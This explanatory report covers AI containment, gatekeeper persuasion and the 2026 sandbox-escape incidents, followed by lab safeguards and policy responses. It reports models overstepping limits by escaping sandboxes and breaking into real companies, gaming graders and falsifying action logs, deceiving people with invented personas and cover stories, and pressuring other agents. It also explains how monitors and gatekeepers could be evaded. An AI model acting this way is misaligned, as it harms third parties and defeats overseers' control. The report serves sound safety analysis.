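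But safety depends more on the gatekeepers who are easiest to persuade than on the average one. Suppose shifts follow a bell curve around 13 points. With a standard deviation of 20, about 5.5 per cent of gatekeepers would move the 45 points needed. With a standard deviation of 10, fewer than one in 1,000 would. If ten projects each have three gatekeepers, any of whom can open their project's box alone, the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is about 82 per cent in the first case and 2 per cent in the second. All these figures are invented except the 13, which comes from people with no commitment to defend. Still, the example shows why we can't judge how safe gatekeepers are from average effects alone, which are what most of these studies report.

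A boxed AI would have several advantages over the models in the studies. It could talk to its keepers for months, and to many of them at once. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain the persuasive effect or add to it. The AI could also improve with practice if it kept records of what had worked. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that training a model on persuasion made it much more persuasive. Resetting the AI between conversations would erase its records, but not whatever it had learned in training.

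The keepers have advantages too. They know the persuader is an AI, although researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. They can also take breaks and ask for advice, as pinkgothic pointed out. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were all strangers to the listeners, and that AI may not have the same advantage over friends or doctors. A colleague's objection may therefore influence a keeper more than anything the AI writes. That protection would weaken if the keepers came to regard the AI as a colleague.

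Like one of datawitch's readers, *levels of superpersuasion* points out that prisoners seldom talk their way out. If Linch is right that current systems are no more persuasive than an ordinary professional, the comparison is fair for now and suggests that AI systems would seldom succeed either. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch accepts that AI is well within the human range today but thinks it is reasonably likely to go far beyond the best human persuaders in the near future, which would end the comparison's relevance. Studies of existing models cannot rule that out, and the human persuaders in those studies do not show where the limit of persuasion might be.

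### An experiment that would measure the gap

According to *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the most common ways of evaluating influence are automated because developers can repeat them regularly. They mostly measure the AI's behavior rather than its effect on the person. To find out how often an AI can talk its way out, researchers would need human gatekeepers and a box those gatekeepers can actually open.

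The gatekeepers should be people who do similar work, such as security staff, with training and a clear rule against release. Opening the box should have a real consequence, such as the loss of money set aside for a charity of the gatekeeper's choice. The researchers would count releases and ignore opinions. Each gatekeeper would talk to the AI for an hour a day over a week or two, since several AI parties in the games won only after the required time had passed.

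The experiment would randomly assign each gatekeeper to a model trying to get out, a skilled human playing the AI, or a model with no such goal. The last group would show how often people open the box for reasons of their own. Other groups could test the safeguards one at a time: short and slow replies, a warden, a compulsory three-day wait, or a second gatekeeper who has to agree.

The experiment would have to be large, because the proportion of gatekeepers who open the box could be small. If none of n gatekeepers opens it, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is under 1 per cent would therefore take 300 gatekeepers with no releases, and showing that it is under 0.1 per cent would take 3,000. Recruiting thousands of people is possible, since AISI has run dozens of studies of AI influence with more than 80,000 participants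 in total. But a fortnight with a trained guard costs far more than a 14-minute chat with a volunteer.

The hardest part of such an experiment would be letting the AI try as hard as it would in reality. An ethics board would rightly forbid it to threaten people, exploit their private troubles or lie to them about a sick relative, but a hostile AI would ignore those limits. If many gatekeepers let the AI out despite the limits, that would be strong evidence against relying on people to contain it. If none did, the result would apply only to an AI that obeyed them.

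## The containment failures of 2026

In 2026, AI models escaped several sandboxes and acted on the open internet, sometimes breaking into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. These sandboxes differed considerably from the sealed machine in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

### How laboratories run their models

Companies now build models to work as agents, which write and run programs, edit files and search the web. An agent needs a computer for this, and developers don't want it to practise on an important one. The sandbox in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is an isolated virtual computer in the cloud that carries out the actions the model chooses, while the model runs on other machines. An escape from a sandbox may therefore mean only that the model's actions have reached somewhere off limits, while the model stays on its developer's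 hardware and staff can still switch it off.

Many sandboxes are not fully sealed. Programmers rely on packages of other people's code, so OpenAI let its agents fetch packages through an internal service that had limited internet access. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2017 that staff would disable parts of an inconvenient box, but OpenAI's designers left an opening from the start so that the agents could work.

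Most of the year's known failures happened in cybersecurity tests. In the usual format, called capture the flag, the tester hides secret information on another machine and asks the model to break in and get it. Developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, so they turn off the filters that would normally block an attack. The sandbox then has to contain a capable model that is following instructions to break into computers.

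### A message from Mythos

In April, Anthropic disclosed that during an internal test it had put its new Claude Mythos Preview model in a restricted sandbox and told it to try to escape. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model reached the internet, then emailed the researcher in charge and published details of what it had done. The researcher learned of the escape from the email.

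The model was following instructions when it broke out, so the incident was mainly a test of the box, and the box failed. However, the model also published the details, which was not part of escaping. The failure was unusually easy to notice because the model announced it.

A more serious incident had already happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found out only in August, from a batch of transcripts that its first search for such incidents had missed.

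### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The trouble had begun two months earlier.

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, and many to work without the internet. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the package service, asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May some agents had used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know about the message board.

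On 26 June agents took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack flawed software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents carried on until they crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI then blocked the routes it knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A day later, agents had used a different flaw to get back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

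The agents chose Hugging Face because some of them had impossible tasks and guessed that the company might hold material about the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, and worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

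Many of these agents had already worked out the answers they needed to submit. They believed an automatic grader would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the grader. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private collections of code. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to relate to the tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with public models or datasets.

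Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. When it told the public on 16 July, it knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. An alert about OpenAI's own network came on 19 July, the day agents took full control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role a day later, twelve days after the agents got back onto the internet.

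Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because they measure from different starting points. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The agents spent the first part of that period on other companies' systems. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, which agrees with Hugging Face's figure of "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", as skybrian quotes it.

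OpenAI also reported that week, on 20 July, that a different, unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused that model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Other companies check their tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents within a day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all three to tests by Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs such evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

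In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, Claude wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly by reasoning that the computers must be fake because they gave the year as 2026.

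The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had no connection with the exercise. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had also got online during a capture-the-flag test and broken into another organisation, which Meta did not name. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributes the open connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that the model also altered the victim's internal systems. OpenAI then said that Irregular's mistake had let OpenAI's models reach the internet too.

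A case involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was milder, and Moonshot did not disclose it. The American firm Frontier Security was testing the model in a sandbox built with software from AISI and had left outgoing internet access open by mistake. The Next Web (2026) reports that Kimi found the test's answer key on GitHub, downloaded it and read off the solution. It did not hack anyone. According to Callahan, Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI blamed the firm's sandbox setup.

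In September OpenAI paused a training run about two and a half hours after a warning that reportedly came within 15 minutes. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the company took two months to detect and report the tip.

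### Did any model talk its way out?

None of these escapes is known to have depended on persuading a person. The models either broke through flawed software or used a connection that somebody had left open.

The closest case to persuasion was the AISI test in which a model tried and failed to get malicious code past a software maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) adds that the model, Mythos 5, invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour. The team found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs and no resulting harm.

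AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the maintainer was guarding a project rather than the box, so this was not an escape. But nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. It did so because deception looked useful for the task, and a boxed AI could have the same reason to deceive its gatekeeper.

OpenAI's agents considered persuasion but decided against it. One proposed sending the owner of a dataset a single polite email asking for access, and asked the others to approve or veto the idea. Another rejected it as social engineering, even though the group was breaking into the servers where the data was stored.

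The agents were much more willing to try to persuade each other. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to do so. Another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first accepted this as permission. Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that recruited others to risk failing their own tasks for the benefit of the group, sometimes under considerable pressure. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, but the rest went along easily, which should worry a laboratory that uses one AI to guard another.

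People made some of the important decisions, but no model had to argue with them. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the test on 27 June but judged that they didn't need to. AISI's staff opened the connection to the internet because the agents needed tools from it.

These failures don't show that gatekeepers are hard to persuade. The tests were about attacking software, and the models could escape that way, so they had little reason to try persuading people. If laboratories make their sandboxes much harder to break, persuasion may become the easier route.

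### Four companies, but fewer separate faults

News of failures involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot came out in less than three weeks. The failures were less independent than the number of companies suggests, so they are weaker evidence than they seem for Sotala's claim that more projects make an escape likelier.

| Case | Who ran the sandbox | How the model got online | Time before its developer or tester knew |
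|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Broke out, on instruction | – |
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | OpenAI | Broke out | 12 days |
| Claude, four incidents | Irregular | Connection open by mistake | Up to about seven months |
| OpenAI models in outside tests | Irregular | Connection open by mistake | – |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | Connection open by mistake | – |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Frontier Security | Connection open by mistake | – |
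| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Connection open on purpose | 3 days |

The dates of the disclosures are a poor guide to when the failures happened. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for failures, and it found some spread over the months since January. Several companies reported at once partly because people had started to check.

Three of the companies also shared an evaluator. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four Claude incidents came from tests built by one partner. This is a common-cause failure, so it should count as one containment failure even though it affected several companies.

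Frontier Security separately made the same type of mistake, and OpenAI's own sandbox failed in another way. The four companies therefore had about three independent failures among them. Even these may share a cause, because testers had been treating sandboxes for fictional exercises as low-risk. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and Anthropic says such tests need the same security as any other system that runs its models.

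The number of projects still matters when they share a fault. Irregular's mistake gave the models a way out, but what happened next depended on the model. Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had identified as real, while Anthropic's research model stopped. Each additional company that used the faulty tests added more models that might get out and do harm.

The number of test runs matters too. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, though the January case shows that this count was too low. A risk that small is easy to miss in a few hundred trials, but a large laboratory runs enough of them to expect several failures. At AISI, where the internet was open and the task very hard, about one run in 12 involved unsanctioned behaviour. These rates measure different things, but both suggest that a single busy project can have more chances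 to fail than several small ones.

The formula for many projects treats each AI's attempt as separate, but OpenAI's case also shows that attempts can be linked. Once one agent had found a way out, it could tell hundreds of others. An escape can make the next one easier even after the first AI has stopped running. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. At AISI, too, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had set up.

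The 2026 failures give Sotala's claim some support, though less than a count of four companies would imply. They also suggest that anyone estimating the risk of escape should count sandboxes and test runs as well as projects.

### A warning, or a badly run test?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

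The agents' behaviour gives this reading considerable support. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. Yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during its main phase quickly joined in. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. Agents successfully falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only on a small scale and, as far as the investigators could tell, to fool the grader rather than people.

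Others put more of the blame on the tests. A co-author of Hugging Face's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the company believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI (2026) had similarly described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Irregular denied that Meta's case was a sandbox escape. Anthropic concluded in July that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told Claude that nothing Claude could reach was real.

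The test conditions were unusual. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. The company also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

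Faulty tests explain how the models got out, but they don't fully explain why some kept going after they recognised that their targets were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the company's first report, similarly blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, as when Mythos 5 decided that the date proved its surroundings were fake. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

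Anthropic tested one possible cause by training a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, did not misbehave as much. A flawed test in training may therefore give a model a weakness to exploit and also teach it to look for others.

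The models were only pursuing assigned tasks, but that is not very reassuring either. Bostrom's pi calculator has no wish to be free, yet it would leave its box to calculate more digits. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that cares only about its score and is bound to fail if it stays inside loses nothing by trying to get out, so by the rule for when an escape attempt is worthwhile, even a tiny chance of success is enough.

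Schneier, a security expert, focuses on the company instead. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also got loose, and asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under computer fraud law. He adds that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI could all stop their models once they knew what was happening, and none of the models was a superintelligence. The harm was small partly because the agents were trying to get test answers, and little else they could reach was useful for that. An AI with a more ambitious goal could have done far more with the same access in the twelve days before OpenAI found out.

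## How laboratories isolate powerful systems, and what would make it stronger

After the summer's failures, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened the isolation around their models and published accounts of the changes. These mostly affect networks and monitoring. They do much less to address the risk that an AI might persuade staff to help it escape, or the risk from other laboratories with weaker isolation.

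### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

In August, Anthropic concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When Irregular left a connection open by mistake, no other safeguard blocked Claude from the internet. Anthropic has since asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep those models offline by default, and to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.

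Before testing begins, the tester should tell the model to try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. The prompt should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, while a model that believes the false statement may decide that the internet it has found is part of a simulation.

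OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise advises companies to assume that any single control can fail. Code from OpenAI's high-risk models must now run in a virtual machine behind two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster of computers. Other controls stop the running software from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that a sandbox can reach, such as the package service its agents escaped through.

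| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None for high-risk work, apart from a service that supplies stored web content | Off by default in cybersecurity tests; live access suspended for all internal evaluations in October |
| Changing the limits | Running software can't alter its own network boundaries | Automated review of changes to infrastructure code |
| Monitoring | Reasoning and actions, whenever the strongest models use tools in training or tests | Real-time watch for escape attempts and unexpected internet access |
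| Stopping a model | Staff pause it if they can't rule out a severe alert in 30 minutes | The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Restarting | Case-by-case review | Some high-risk training stays paused until staff review it |

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to decide whether a severe alert is false. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents averaged about 160 actions an hour, so agents working at that pace could take about 160 actions before anyone had to act. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut models down automatically, and is working on a system that ends a test if nobody answers the alert.

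The 30-minute rule deals with one human weakness, doing nothing when in doubt. It might not have helped on 27 June, because the staff on call weren't in doubt when they let the agents carry on.

Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the reasoning models write out before they act. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive cover story. OpenAI's monitors also check actions, which are harder to disguise. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better, so Anthropic adapted its training monitor to discourage this.

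The August rules were mainly for cybersecurity tests. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious misbehaviour elsewhere. In some cases, Claude used link shorteners to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic then cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). AISI has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

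Testing models without the live web is safer but less informative. Many customers will use the models on the live web, and these tests can't show directly how a model behaves there. A stored copy of the web can replace some of it, but several of the October cases involved real forms and paid or restricted data, which a copy may not reproduce.

OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on managing dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires a public risk report every three to six months.

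### Does keeping a model inside the company make it safe?

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. The models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

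An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's statement. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models.

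Companies usually still use the models they don't release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used an unreleased model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it trains without planning to release them. A model that writes a company's code may write some of the code meant to contain it, and people who can change its access use it every day.

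Restricting a model to internal use prevents some harm, because customers can't misuse it and the company can switch off every copy, unless someone has stolen one. Mills describes a compromise that some people favour, in which the strongest models stay inside the companies while outsiders use products based on them. That would spread some of the benefits, but it would not strengthen the models' isolation.

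A company that stopped releasing its best models would also leave outsiders with less to inspect. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) found in July that no law governed the security of internal deployments. The company may therefore escape the scrutiny that comes with a release, just as its models become harder to contain.

### The right to open the box and the means to do it

A laboratory may have strict rules about who is allowed to release an AI, while many other people are physically able to let it out. Suppose five directors must all agree to a release, but any of 30 engineers can change the network settings. The AI could then escape by persuading one engineer, without ever talking to the directors. If each engineer has an independent 1 per cent chance of being persuadable, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one is.

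The directors' rule has force only if the network enforces it. Changing the network's settings could require separate approvals from several people, and nobody should hold a password that bypasses this. Anthropic has moved in that direction by reducing the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its computing clusters also block outgoing traffic by default.

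Stopping an AI should be easier than releasing it. If any employee can pause a run but several must approve its restart, an AI that persuades one person gains very little. OpenAI's new incident plan will specify who may pause or isolate a system and who approves its return.

Levy, Yang and Pelrine's example of an engineer who turns down a monitor shows that an AI might never have to ask for release, because people who can silence alarms are also gatekeepers in practice. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had, without any persuasion, dismissed some warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, so those exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

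### How many gatekeepers should have to agree?

Suppose five gatekeepers guard an AI, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being persuadable. If any one of them can open the box, the chance of a wrongful release is

1 − 0.9^5 = 41 per cent.

If all five must agree, it is

0.1^5 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

A strict rule also makes it harder to approve a justified release. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 90 per cent chance that each gatekeeper would independently approve such a release.

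| Approvals required | Chance of a wrongful release (illustrative) | Chance that a justified release goes through (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | More than 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring unanimity would block about two in five justified releases, although the gatekeepers could reconsider when they had better evidence. Requiring four approvals would block only 8 per cent and still keep the chance of a wrongful release to about 1 in 2,200. Either rule seems reasonable for a decision that may be irreversible.

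The figure of 1 in 100,000 holds only if the five gatekeepers judge independently. Suppose they sit together and read one conversation with the AI. An argument that works on one of them may work on them all. If the AI has a 1 per cent chance of finding an argument that persuades everybody, the chance that all five give in is at least 1 per cent. That is at least 1,000 times the original figure, even if each person's overall chance of giving in is still 10 per cent.

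A persuaded colleague can do as much damage, because the other gatekeepers may trust that person far more than they trust the AI. The AI has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one persuadable gatekeeper among the five. If that person then argues for release, and each of the other four has a 50 per cent chance of going along, the overall chance that all five agree is 2.6 per cent. Something similar happened among OpenAI's agents, when one dropped its doubts about the attack because another had posted a go-ahead.

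The gatekeepers should therefore hold separate conversations with the AI and record their votes before they discuss the decision. The drawback is that a gatekeeper who can ask a colleague for advice is harder to fool. As a compromise, they could share objections to release at any time but arguments for it only after the vote. An AI could exploit that rule to stay in its box, but this poses little danger.

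Replacing the people with AI reviewers doesn't restore independence if the reviewers resemble the AI they are judging. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. One person reading a transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years, so there was little alternative to using a machine. But Claude might overlook the same things in a transcript that another version of Claude overlooked while producing it. Adding a second AI reviewer from a different company would be an easy way to check for this.

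### Making persuasion harder

A laboratory could leave the final decision to reviewers whom the AI doesn't know and can't talk to. The studies of persuasion conflict on how much an AI gains from knowing its listener, so anonymity alone may not achieve much. Preventing conversation probably matters more, because the AI then can't answer the reviewers' doubts one by one. But the reviewers can't question the AI either, so they have to rely on test results and on what other staff tell them. If they read the AI's transcripts, it can address them there without knowing their names.

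Waiting periods would protect against decisions like SoundLogic's, which he later regretted. If a few days' wait made half of the persuaded gatekeepers change their minds, each person's chance of giving in would fall from 10 to 5 per cent. The chance of a wrongful release would fall from 41 to 23 per cent if any one of them can open the box, and from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3 million if all must agree. Nobody has measured how much a few days would help. The gatekeepers should have no contact with the AI during the wait, or it will use the time to reinforce its case.

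Waiting three days before connecting an AI to a new network would cause little disruption, though the same delay before every answer would make the AI useless for most work. The main danger is that the delay could keep the AI from helping in a real emergency. An AI trying to escape would also claim there was an emergency, so any exception to the rule should depend on evidence from outside the box.

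Short and slow messages reduced the AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. At the debaters' pace of 54 words every 95 seconds, a 3,000-word report would take about an hour and a half to arrive, which a researcher might accept. A program of 50,000 words would take a day, which is too slow for a software company. This restriction therefore suits conversations about the AI's own safety or access better than ordinary work.

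Recording those conversations lets a colleague, or a warden like the one Wachowiak and colleagues tested, notice that a gatekeeper is wavering. But it also means that more people read what the AI writes. Staff may be less frank with the AI if they know their managers will read the conversations, which could make the AI less useful and the staff's doubts harder to spot.

The narrowest channel limits the AI to a fixed list of possible answers, as in the oracle designs. This rules out nearly everything today's agents do, such as writing programs and searching the web. A laboratory could still use such a list when staff need a fact from the AI to decide what access the AI should have, but it would be better to get that fact from another source.

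### Raising the standard of the weakest laboratory

A laboratory that did all this would lower only its own part of the risk. In the earlier example of ten unequal projects, the weakest accounted for most of the 14 per cent total. If a common standard cut that project's yearly risk from 10 to 2 per cent, the total would fall to 6.3 per cent, whereas perfect boxes at the other nine would lower it only to 10 per cent.

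A minimum standard could start with the practices that Anthropic asks of its testing partners. Evaluators often work for more than one developer, so an evaluator that adopts these practices for Anthropic will probably use them for its other clients. But the practices would spread only to laboratories that hire careful evaluators, and those laboratories are unlikely to have the weakest isolation.

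Laboratories also need to hear about each other's failures. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find break-ins it had missed for months, yet no law required OpenAI to disclose anything. Booth explains that two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature originally passed would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and blamed lobbying for the change.

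A threshold based on damage makes little sense for containment failures, because a harmless escape can expose the same flaw as a disastrous one. A better trigger would be the escape itself, or any unplanned internet access. After the attack, fifteen state attorneys general had to write to OpenAI for more information, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop.

Outside inspectors could also check companies' reports about themselves, if they have enough freedom to investigate. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period omits the alert of 27 June and the weeks in which the agents built their first message board. The investigators could study the agents' behaviour closely but had much less chance to study why OpenAI's staff didn't stop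 it.

METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report had different limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers know this only because the reviewers disclosed it. Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

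An inspector can check a laboratory's reasoning by reading documents, but checking its sandboxes would mean choosing which ones to examine, trying to break them, and interviewing the night staff. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited safety systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". Nuclear operators often rely on an air gap, meaning that a critical system has no physical connection to the internet. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that no such connection exists than to confirm that software permissions are set correctly.

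### Shared tools and shared faults

Small laboratories can't each build a first-class sandbox, so shared tools help. AISI published a toolkit for building sandboxes in August 2025 and released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether AI agents can break out of them, in March 2026. Both make it easier to meet a common standard.

But when many laboratories use the same sandbox, one unknown flaw can let an AI escape at any of them. Good software also has to be configured well, and Frontier Security configured AISI's software badly when it tested Kimi K3.

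Sharing a test among laboratories is safer than sharing a sandbox, because a gap in the test may leave a flaw undiscovered but doesn't create the same flaw in every laboratory. A standard could therefore require a result, for example that no single fault may give an AI access to the internet, and let each laboratory choose its own software. Different sandboxes would be harder to inspect than one approved product, and more expensive for small laboratories, but a weakness in one would be less likely to exist in the rest.

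### How far coordination has come

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Meta's model had broken into another organisation that summer.

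Shared alerts are probably the most useful part, since a warning can help a laboratory that has accepted no other rules. How much they help depends on which incidents the signers count as serious. A threshold as high as California's would have excluded all of the year's known sandbox failures.

The United States has a voluntary framework, called for by a June executive order, that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to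 The Information.

Because the framework ties testing to release, a model that a company keeps for internal use might never be tested, however powerful it is and however many staff work with it. A containment rule would need to apply from a different point, such as when a laboratory first lets a new model use tools.

Companies that want to coordinate face a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed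 a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

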